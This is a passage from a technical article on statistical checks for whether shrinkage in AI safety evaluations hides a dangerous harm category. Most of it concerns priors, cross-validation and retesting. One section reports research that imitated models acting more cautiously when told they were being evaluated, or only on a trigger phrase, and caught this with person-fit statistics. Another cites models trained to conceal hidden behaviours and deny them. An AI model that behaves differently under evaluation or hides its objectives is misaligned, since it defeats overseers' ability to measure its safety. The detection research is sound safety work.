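| 3 in 25 | 12% | 0.08 | 3.0% | 4.2% to 30.0% |
| 0 in 22 | 0% | 0.07 | 2.0% | 0% to 14.9% |

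The warning sign is a low weight together with a shrunken rate near or outside the edge of the category's own interval. In the third row, 92% of the estimate comes from the prior, and the shrunken rate is below the whole interval. In the last row, the category's own 22 prompts are compatible with a rate of nearly 15%, which is easy to miss because the estimate is only 2.0%.

A large gap between the two estimates can arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that shrinkage hid a high true rate. A category with a true rate of 2% produces three or more harmful responses in 25 prompts about 1.3% of the time, and the shrunken rate is then the better estimate. The table also misses a dangerous category that happened to produce few harmful responses. A category with a true rate of 6% produces two or fewer in 100 prompts about 6% of the time, and both estimates then look ordinary.

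Evaluators can compare rankings in the same way. Hardy and colleagues ranked models on nine agent benchmarks by raw score and by the model effects from their regressions. With one regression for all nine benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.85 on six of them. With a separate regression for each benchmark, it was only 0.11 to 0.34, because each benchmark had too little data to separate the models from their scaffolds and shrinkage compressed the differences between models. But some of the disagreement is not due to shrinkage, because raw scores include the advantages a model gets from its scaffold, which the regression is meant to remove. Hardy and colleagues treat the correlation as a test of sensitivity to assumptions, not of accuracy.

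### Leaving out the suspect group

An unusual group affects the prior that the evaluator uses to judge it. In the running example, the 6% category accounts for nearly all of the between-group variance of 0.76. With that variance, the raw rates have an expected standard deviation of √(0.76 + 2.15) = 1.71 points, so a raw rate of 6% is only (6 − 2.2)/1.71 = 2.2 standard deviations from the centre, which is unremarkable for one category among 20.

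The remedy is to fit the centre and the variance to the other 19 categories. These have a centre of 2%, no between-group variance and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the suspect category is now 4/1.4 = 2.9 standard deviations from the centre. Suppression typically shows up as a jump like this when the suspect category is left out of the fit.

Under a normal distribution, a deviation that far above the centre has a probability of 0.002, which gives about a 4% chance of seeing one in at least one of 20 categories. The exact binomial formula, which suits small counts better, gives a probability of 0.0155 that a category with a true rate of 2% produces six or more harmful responses in 100 prompts. If all 20 categories had that rate, at least one would reach six in 27% of runs (1 − (1 − 0.0155)²⁰). The 2% is itself an estimate from 1,900 prompts, and allowing for that uncertainty raises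 the 27% to about a third.

The data therefore do not show whether the category is dangerous. This agrees with the earlier calculation, which found a 43% probability that six harmful responses came from a 6% category. Eight or more would be much stronger evidence, because 20 ordinary categories produce such a count in only about 2% of runs. However, the 6% category reaches eight in only a quarter of runs.

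The refit is useful for testing but not for producing new estimates. The other 19 categories show no between-group variance, so a prior fitted to them would pull the suspect category's estimate all the way to 2%.

Leaving out one group fails when two are unusual. If two categories have a rate of 6% and the evaluator leaves out only one, the other still inflates the variance, and the omitted category is again only 2.2 standard deviations from the centre. Leaving out both brings the distance back to 2.9. An evaluator should also try omitting the two or three highest categories together, and should count every category that might have been singled out when judging how surprising the result is.

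The same technique can show how far a whole analysis depends on one group. Hardy and colleagues refitted their regression, leaving out one model or one benchmark at a time. Differences between models accounted for 2.8% to 3.6% of the variance, whichever model they removed. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from scientific papers, reduced the reliability of the rankings more than removing any other benchmark did. The signal-to-noise ratio then fell below the range of 2 to 3 that they use as a detection limit. They traced most of the loss to one scaffold used only on that benchmark.

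### Simulating tables from the fitted model

In a posterior predictive check, the evaluator uses the fitted model to simulate many new tables of results and checks whether the real table looks like them. Whether this can reveal an isolated effect depends on which statistic the evaluator compares. The average rate is useless for this, because the model's centre was fitted to the data and the simulations will reproduce the average almost perfectly. The highest category rate and the spread between categories are more informative. The evaluator should draw the simulated categories' rates from the fitted prior, because rates drawn from each category's own posterior have already moved toward that category's data, which makes the data look less surprising.

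In the run described earlier, the dangerous category had six harmful responses and the moment estimate of the between-group variance was zero, so the fitted model gives every category a rate of 2.2%. The highest category has six or more harmful responses in 38% of tables simulated from this model, so the real table passes the check. It also passes a check on spread, because the raw rates varied slightly less than expected from binomial noise. With nine harmful responses in the dangerous category, the real table would fail the first check, because the highest category reaches nine in only about 1% of simulated tables.

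More prompts help, but the check can still miss an effect that has widened the fitted prior. Suppose each category has 400 prompts and the dangerous one gives 24 harmful responses. A model with a single rate of 2.2% almost never produces a count that high, so the check shows that complete pooling is wrong. The beta prior with the running example's between-group variance produces a count that high in a little over 10% of simulated tables, because the dangerous category itself made that variance large. An evaluator who looked only at the highest category would therefore accept the fitted prior.

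The gap between the highest category and the runner-up works better here. If the runner-up has 14 harmful responses, the gap is ten, and only about 4% of tables simulated from the beta prior have a gap that large. The prior usually spreads categories fairly smoothly, whereas the real table has 19 similar categories and one far above them. This check would miss a pair of dangerous categories, because their similar counts would leave only a small gap between them. Evaluators should choose the comparison before they see the table, since almost any table will have some feature that looks unusual.

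### Refitting with other priors

The evaluator can test how much an estimate depends on the prior by refitting with priors that range from weak to strong shrinkage and checking whether the conclusion changes.

Wolbers and colleagues did this for the GALLIUM trial, which compared two antibody treatments, each combined with chemotherapy, in 1,202 patients with follicular lymphoma. Overall, the newer antibody reduced the rate of disease progression or death, with a hazard ratio of 0.66 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.85). But in patients rated low-risk on a standard prognostic index, the raw hazard ratio was 1.17 (0.63 to 2.19), which points toward harm. That subgroup had only 40 of the trial's 245 events.

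The next table shows the subgroup's estimate under six priors. A smaller scale means stronger shrinkage, but scales can't be compared directly between the two kinds of model. The last column shows roughly how much of the distance between 0.66 and 1.17, on the log scale, remains in each estimate.

| Model | Scale of the prior | Hazard ratio | Distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient characteristic at a time | 1 | 0.89 | 52% |
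| | 0.30 | 0.78 | 29% |
| | 0.15 | 0.72 | 15% |
| All characteristics together | 1 | 0.75 | 22% |
| | 0.30 | 0.73 | 18% |
| | 0.03 | 0.68 | 5% |

All six shrunken estimates point toward benefit, although the unshrunken estimate points toward harm. The size of the benefit depends on the prior, ranging from an 11% to a 32% reduction in the rate of events. Only a prior that kept more than about 73% of the distance would have left the estimate on the side of harm. The prior made more difference in the models with one characteristic, probably because a single characteristic has only a few levels from which to estimate a variance.

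The trial cannot show which direction is right. The raw estimate is about 1.8 standard errors from the overall effect, which is suggestive, but the most extreme of several noisy subgroup estimates could easily be that far away. A careful report would therefore say that the estimated benefit in low-risk patients comes mainly from the results in other patients.

This check fails when all the priors are built on the same wrong assumption. All six GALLIUM models pull the subgroup toward the overall effect, so their agreement on benefit does not test whether low-risk patients belong with the others. When Wolbers and colleagues simulated a drug that did not work in one subgroup, all six versions of shrinkage were biased toward benefit. An evaluator should therefore vary the prior's centre as well as its scale, for example by giving a suspect harm category its own centre or no shrinkage.

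### Cross-validation and information criteria

Analysts often choose between models by how well they predict. Leave-one-out cross-validation leaves out each result in turn, fits the model to the rest, and scores it by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the omitted result. The scores are then added up. Information criteria such as WAIC, which HiBayES uses, approximate the same total from a single fit. The biology uplift trial used cross-validation to compare pooled and unpooled models.

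A model's total cross-validation score is a poor guide to how well it fits one small group. For example, one run had six harmful responses to the dangerous category's 100 prompts and 38 to the other 1,900. A model that gives all prompts the same rate scores −212.5, and a model that gives the dangerous category its own rate scores −211.1, where higher is better. The difference is 1.4, with a standard error of 2.2. An evaluator would reasonably call that a tie, although the two models give the category very different rates, 2.2% and 6%.

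The cross-validation difference remains unconvincing even when other evidence is overwhelming. With 400 prompts per category, and 24 harmful responses in the dangerous one against an average of eight in the others, cross-validation favors the separate rate by 8.9, which is less than two standard errors of 5.0. Yet a category with a true rate of 2%, the average of the others, would give 24 or more harmful responses in fewer than one run in 100,000. The standard error is large because nearly all of the gain comes from those 24 responses, which cross-validation treats as a few unusual results among 8,000.

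Adding up the scores separately for each category at least shows the evaluator where the models differ. In the smaller example, the dangerous category contributes 1.3 of the 1.4 points. A near-tie in the total should never count as evidence that the groups are alike.

The usual shortcut for cross-validation is also unreliable in small groups. It reweights the original fit to approximate removing each result, which avoids refitting the model every time. If a group has only one result, removing it leaves the prior as the only information about the group, and reweighting cannot reliably approximate so large a change. Software reports a diagnostic, k, for each result and warns when it exceeds 0.7.

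Bindoff shows that ignoring the problem can change a decision. On a dataset of counts with 97 unreliable results, the shortcut favoured the more complex of two models by 4.9 standard errors. Refitting at the recommended threshold still gave 3.4, but an exact calculation gave 1.0, too little to distinguish the models. Averaging over the possible values of the group's effect before reweighting fixes the problem, and it reproduced an exact analysis that had taken 82 minutes of refitting.

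A warning about k can mean that the model cannot predict an isolated result from the rest of the data. It does not by itself mean that the group is dangerous or that the model is wrong. In the regression by Hardy and colleagues, k exceeded 0.7 for only 21 of 29,923 results. Nineteen of these were the only result in their group, and the other two made up a group of their own. In a safety table, the shrunken estimate for such a group comes mostly from the prior.

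### Person-fit statistics

The other checks start from groups that the evaluator has already defined. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, works with individual prompts and can find unusual patterns that cut across categories. It models the chance that language model m gives the safe response to prompt j as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_m − b_j))),

where θ_m is the model's ability, b_j is the prompt's difficulty and a_j, its discrimination, is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The ability θ_m is a single pooled score for behaviour on all the prompts.

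Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this formula to responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. They used two kinds of shrinkage: a standard normal prior pulls each model's estimated ability toward the average, and further priors stabilise the estimates of the prompts' difficulty and discrimination. The priors on the prompts clearly removed noise. The researchers fitted the formula to responses from half of the models, picked the 25 HarmBench prompts with the highest estimated discrimination, and re-estimated their discrimination on the other half. The prompts kept 38% of their apparent discrimination without these priors and 76% with them.

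A pooled ability can reveal differences between models that all look safe. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one benchmark, while their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this extra resolution comes from the scale. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 look alike, but the corresponding harmful-response rates, 4.3% and 0.1%, are clearly different.

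A person-fit statistic measures how well one ability explains a model's individual responses. Let x_j be 1 for a safe response and 0 otherwise, and let l be the log-likelihood of the responses:

l = Σ [x_j log P_j + (1 − x_j) log(1 − P_j)].

The statistic l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of l. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern of responses is improbable for a model of that ability, even if the total score is ordinary.

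Suppose a test has ten easy prompts, which a model of a given ability answers safely 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it answers safely 10% of the time. If the model answers nine easy prompts and one hard one safely, l_z is zero. If it answers eight easy prompts and two hard ones safely, the total is still ten, but l_z is −1.5. With six easy and four hard, l_z is −4.5.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic on 196 HarmBench prompts. They imitated models that behave more safely in tests than in use by adding system prompts that told the model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every prompt, only to prompts in the model's weakest harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the alarm threshold at −0.87 so that it flagged 10% of 171 unaltered models.

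| Where the model became more cautious | Typical change in ability | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 0.24 to 0.35 | 28 of 31 |
| Prompts with the trigger only | 0.24 to 0.35 | 29 of 30 |
| Every prompt | 1.69 | 11 of 31 |

The selective changes barely moved the pooled ability, but the person-fit test detected almost all of them. When shrinkage may have hidden an isolated effect, an evaluator can therefore look for an unremarkable pooled score with a very negative l_z. The test usually missed the uniform change because a model that becomes more cautious everywhere resembles an ordinary model with a higher ability. An evaluator who has an earlier ability estimate for the same model can check whether it has shifted. With 40 prompts, that comparison detected 84% of the uniform changes, and the two tests together detected 94% to 97% of each kind of change.

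These figures do not carry over directly to small rises in harm. The experiment covered changes toward caution, made by instructions rather than training, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch. The changes were also large, whereas a rise in the harmful-response rate from 2% to 6% in a category of 25 prompts adds only one harmful response on average. In a test of 196 prompts that each have a 2% chance of producing a harmful response, that extra response lowers l_z by only about 0.5, which would not take a typical model below the threshold.

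If one model in 20 had changed selectively, a test that catches 90% of changes and wrongly flags 10% of unaltered models would produce about two false alarms for every correct flag. When a model is flagged, the evaluator should inspect the prompts that contribute most to its low l_z. If those prompts come from one category or share a trigger, they point to what the pooled score missed.

Person-fit also assumes that one ability is enough to describe the prompts being pooled. This assumption failed across the eight benchmarks, where a single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models and three factors explained 77%. Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. If an evaluator pooled all three as measures of general safety, a model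 that refuses almost everything could look average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem in the person-fit test by using only HarmBench.

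## Checks that use a known answer or new data

An evaluator can check whether shrinkage hides effects by adding a difference of known size to the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it, or by comparing the estimates with results that the analysis has not used. Checks on a real table of results alone cannot show whether shrinkage has hidden an effect, because nobody knows the true rates behind the table.

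### Planting an effect

A planted effect shows what the complete analysis does to one unusual group. The evaluator has to estimate the prior again in every simulated table, because the unusual group changes the prior too. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the number of prompts and the true rate for each category, such as 20 categories with a rate of 2%.
2. Simulate many tables with no planted effect and analyse each one from scratch. For each method being compared, set the alarm threshold that flags 5% of these ordinary categories.
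3. Raise the rate in one category by a known amount, simulate a new table and repeat the whole analysis. Record whether the method flags that category, how far its estimate is from the true rate and whether its interval contains that rate.
4. Repeat step 3 about 1,000 times, which gives detection rates and coverage a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.
5. Repeat the exercise with other rises, numbers of prompts and choices of category, including the smallest one.

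The evaluator can also plant an effect in real results by relabelling some harmless responses as harmful. To raise the rate of harmful responses from 2% to 6%, the evaluator gives each harmless response a 0.04/0.98 = 4.1% chance of being relabelled. If many prompts are variations on one template, the evaluator should relabel the responses to whole clusters of these prompts in some runs, since a real failure might affect all the variations at once.

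Step 2 is necessary because any method detects more effects with a lower threshold. *Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025), by Dame, Belloni and colleagues, provides an example from drug safety. It compares DuMouchel's two-component shrinkage model with a newer one that shares information among related side effects. On 10,044 real reports, the newer model flagged 245 pairs of drug and side effect, and the older one flagged 15. But the two models used different alarm rules, and nobody knows how many of the extra flags were false. The stronger evidence comes from 1,000 simulated datasets with known true signals, where the newer model did better when the researchers compared detection with false alarms across all thresholds.

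The evaluator should count false alarms in the planted tables as well, because a raised category weakens shrinkage for every category and can push more of the ordinary ones over the threshold.

The next table shows how to lay out the results when one category is raised and the other 19 are at 2%. The values are calculated, not simulated. Detection is based on raw counts, with borderline counts flagged only part of the time to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. The last two columns are based on the usual empirical Bayes interval, with the centre and the between-group variance assumed known.

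| Prompts per category | Rise in points | Variance estimate is zero | Rise detected | Average error of shrunken estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 51% | 18% | −0.9 points | under 1% |
| 100 | 2 | 43% | 37% | −1.7 points | under 1% |
| 100 | 4 | 21% | 72% | −2.8 points | 2% |
| 400 | 1 | 43% | 38% | −0.9 points | under 1% |
| 400 | 2 | 20% | 78% | −1.4 points | 1% |
| 400 | 4 | 1% | 99% | −1.6 points | 23% |
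| 1,000 | 1 | 29% | 67% | −0.8 points | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4% | 98% | −1.0 points | 12% |
| 1,000 | 4 | under 1% | over 99% | −0.8 points | 46% |

With a fixed prior, shrunken and unshrunken rates would give the same detection rates. In a full simulation, shrunken rates would give lower detection rates wherever the variance estimate is often zero.

Detection improves much faster than estimation. With 1,000 prompts per category, the evaluator detects a 2-point rise 98% of the time, but the shrunken estimate still understates the rise by half on average, and its interval contains the true rate in only 12% of runs. An evaluator who recorded only detection would miss these errors. Raw estimates have no average error in any row, and Wilson intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of runs.

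### Models with a known behaviour

Simulated counts don't test the steps in which a model responds and a judge labels the response. Researchers can test those steps by deliberately giving a model an unwanted behaviour. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for finding hidden behaviour by using 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. Anthropic has also released a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold a hidden objective.

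Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, used system prompts instead of training to produce ten unusual behaviours in Claude models, then ran 50 test conversations per behaviour with and without the prompt. For nine behaviours, the two versions differed clearly in the share of conversations that showed the behaviour. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as often as the modified one, so there was almost no difference to detect.

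The models from these three projects could serve as known positives in a test of shrinkage, although the projects had other aims. An obvious behaviour would be too easy to detect, but the evaluator can make it rarer by mixing responses from two models. Suppose a modified model gives harmful responses to 60% of prompts and the ordinary model to 2%. Replacing about 7% of the ordinary model's responses in one category with responses from the modified model raises the category's harmful-response rate to about 6%. The evaluator can then judge the responses and run the full analysis as usual.

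### Subsampling, reported by group

An evaluator can also draw small samples from a large benchmark and use the full data as the known answer, as Fogliato and colleagues did. Evaluators usually report the average error from such tests, but the same samples give the error for each group. A report should include the average error, the error for the worst group, and the number of groups for which the shrunken estimate has a larger error than the raw one.

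Shrinkage can reduce the average error across groups while increasing the largest error in any one group. In the clinical simulation by Wolbers and colleagues with the largest differences between subgroups, one version of shrinkage reduced the typical error, averaged across subgroups, from 0.23 to 0.20 but raised the largest typical error in any subgroup from 0.34 to 0.39.

Overlap between the sample and the full data can bias the comparison. If the evaluator draws 100 of a category's 400 prompts and scores the estimate against all 400, the raw estimate's squared error looks 25% smaller than it really is, because the 400 include the sample. Scoring against the other 300 prompts avoids the overlap but makes the reference rate noisier.

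Few safety benchmarks are large enough for this check. Estimating a rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points requires 4,900 prompts in a single category. With fewer prompts, a group may look like the worst only because its reference rate is wrong.

### Simulation-based calibration

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for checking the software that fits a Bayesian model. The evaluator draws true rates from the prior, simulates a table of results from them, and fits the model to that table. The fit produces, say, 99 random draws from the posterior distribution of each rate. The rank of a true rate is the number of draws below it. If the calculation is correct, every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so a histogram of ranks over many simulated tables is roughly flat. Too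 many low ranks mean the estimates tend to be too high.

Uniform ranks also mean that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, on average over the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) stresses that this calibration does not hold for any single parameter value. Under the running example's beta prior, fewer than one category in 1,000 has a true rate of 6% or more, so 1,000 simulated tables of 20 categories would contain about 14 such categories out of 20,000. Even if the intervals missed the true rate in all 14, overall coverage would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. The model would therefore pass the check while suppressing all the high-rate categories the evaluator is looking for.

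Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, note that simulation-based calibration cannot reveal a mismatch between real data and the model's assumptions. Earlier versions also could not detect software that ignores the data and returns the prior, which is complete shrinkage. The true rate and the posterior draws then all come from the prior, so the ranks are still uniform. Modrák and colleagues solve this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood. This reveals software that shrinks more than the model implies, but a correctly computed posterior still passes, however strongly the model itself shrinks.

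The check can also miss errors in how estimates vary together. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which includes an application to language-model decisions, treats uniform ranks from 999 simulations as strong evidence against many software faults, but notes that each parameter can have uniform ranks even when the joint distribution is wrong. An evaluator comparing two harm categories should therefore also check the ranks of the difference between their rates.

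*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to the data an evaluator has. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains, the evaluator draws true values from the posterior for the real data, simulates a second dataset from them, and refits the model to both datasets together. This tests the calculation at the values that matter most, but it still assumes the model is correct, including its prior. After six harmful responses in 100, for example, the posterior under the beta prior gives a probability of only about 0.5% that the rate is 6% or more, so the simulated true rates seldom reach 6%. A planted effect avoids this problem because the evaluator fixes the true rate at 6%, whatever the prior is.

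### Splitting the counts

An evaluator can also hold back part of the real data, fit the model to the rest and test its predictions on the part held back. An evaluator who has the result for each prompt can split the prompts at random within each category. If only the totals are available, *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (Chen and Lei, 2025) shows how to split those instead. For a category with six harmful responses in 100, the method is equivalent to shuffling six harmful and 94 harmless results and dealing 50 into each half. The number of harmful results in one half then follows a hypergeometric distribution. Without conditioning on the observed total, the counts in the two halves are independent binomials with the same true rate.

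The table shows three possible splits. The shrunken rates use the running example's beta prior, although a full check would fit a new prior to the first halves of all 20 categories.

| Harmful in first half | Raw rate | Shrunken rate | Rate in second half | Closer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 50 | 8% | 3.1% | 4% | Shrunken |
| 3 in 50 | 6% | 2.8% | 6% | Raw |
| 2 in 50 | 4% | 2.5% | 8% | Raw |

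The result depends heavily on the split, so the evaluator should average over many splits. Noise in the second half adds the same amount, on average, to the squared error of both methods, so the difference between their errors is unbiased. Averaged over many categories, this difference can show which method predicts better overall. For a single category, the difference is very imprecise, and repeated splits help only a little because they all reuse the same six harmful responses.

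Splitting also tests estimates based on fewer prompts than the evaluator's final estimates will use, which can change whether the raw or the shrunken estimate looks better. If a category's true rate is 6%, the raw estimate from 50 prompts has an expected squared error of 11.3 squared points and the shrunken one has 10.7. With all 100 prompts, the errors are 5.6 and 8.3. A half-and-half split would therefore slightly favour shrinkage for this category, although shrinkage makes the full-sample estimate worse. Using 80 prompts to fit and 20 to test would correctly favour the raw estimate, but a category with a 6% rate produces only about one harmful response in 20 prompts.

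The general method is called data thinning. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) describes it for several kinds of data, including binomial and Poisson counts, and *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that ordinary sample splitting is based on the same principle. Dame and colleagues apply it to drug-safety counts, which have no fixed total corresponding to the number of prompts. They assign each report to the fitting part with a fixed probability, so the split follows a binomial distribution instead of a hypergeometric one. Assigning whole drug and side-effect pairs to one part or the other could have left some drugs or side effects out of one part.

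Dame and colleagues fitted a model to one part of the data and tested how well it predicted which pairs would have any reports in the other. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, thinning with half the data in each part scored 0.88, splitting by pairs scored 0.81, and splitting the individual reports evenly within each pair scored 0.91. When thinning put 90% of the data in the fitting part, the model identified only 12% of the pairs that had reports in the test part, down from 46% with an even split. These figures measure how well the model predicts reports, not how well it identifies harmful drugs, but they illustrate the same problem as the 20-prompt test, that a small test part contains too few events.

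Both parts of a split also share a judge and a pool of prompts. If the judge wrongly labels a certain writing style as harmful, it will do so in both parts, and the prediction will look accurate.

### Testing flagged categories again

New prompts provide the most direct evidence. Suppose a category has six harmful responses in 100, a raw rate of 6%, and shrinkage lowers the estimate to 3.2%. For 200 new prompts, the raw rate predicts 12 harmful responses and the shrunken rate predicts about six. The average count would be 12 if the true rate is 6%, or four if it is 2%.

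With 200 new prompts, the evaluator can set the threshold at eight harmful responses. A category with a true rate of 2% has a 4.9% chance of reaching that threshold, and one with a true rate of 6% has a 92% chance. Smaller rises take far more prompts to detect. For a similar false-alarm rate and 90% detection, separating 4% from 2% takes about 580 prompts, and separating 3% from 2% takes about 2,000.

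The new test should use only the new results, because the evaluator selected the category for its high count in the first run. Alternatively, the evaluator can combine the two runs with Bayes' theorem, starting from the earlier 43% probability that a category with six harmful responses in 100 has a rate of 6% rather than 2%. Each new harmful response multiplies the odds of the 6% rate by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each harmless one multiplies them by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. The probability of the 6% rate falls to about 2% if four of the 200 new responses are harmful, but rises to 63% if eight are and above 99% if 12 are.

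A flagged category's rate tends to fall in the second run because of regression to the mean, so a lower rate does not prove that the shrinkage was right. In the running example, the highest raw rate falls from 6.6% to 4.5% on average, which leaves it at (4.5 − 2.2)/(6.6 − 2.2) = 52% of its original distance from the centre. The shrinkage weight keeps only 26% of that distance. A single follow-up is too noisy to show this difference, but an evaluator who retests flagged categories over many evaluations can compare the share of the distance that remains with the weight. If the share is consistently larger, the model is shrinking those categories too much.

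The evaluator should also retest some unflagged categories, chosen at random or because their own data had little weight in the estimate. If the evaluator retests only categories with high shrunken rates, a category whose rate was suppressed by shrinkage will never be retested.

Software can direct new prompts to the categories with the most uncertainty. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* normally stops sampling a group once its 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. If the estimated rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width by five before checking it, so sampling continues longer. The method saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine tests, but none had a rate low enough to trigger this precaution. A category with a rate of 2% would not trigger it either, and by a rough calculation sampling would stop after about 150 prompts. That is far too few to distinguish 2% from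 4%, so an evaluator looking for such a rise would need to require a narrower interval or raise the 1% threshold.

Retesting also allows a lower threshold in the first run. Suppose the evaluator retests every category with at least four harmful responses in 100, and flags those with at least eight harmful responses to 200 new prompts. This takes an average of about 700 new prompts per evaluation, in addition to the original 2,000. It catches the 6% category in 79% of evaluations, with about one false alarm per eight evaluations. Using the first run alone with a threshold of seven gives slightly fewer false alarms but catches the category in only 39% of evaluations.
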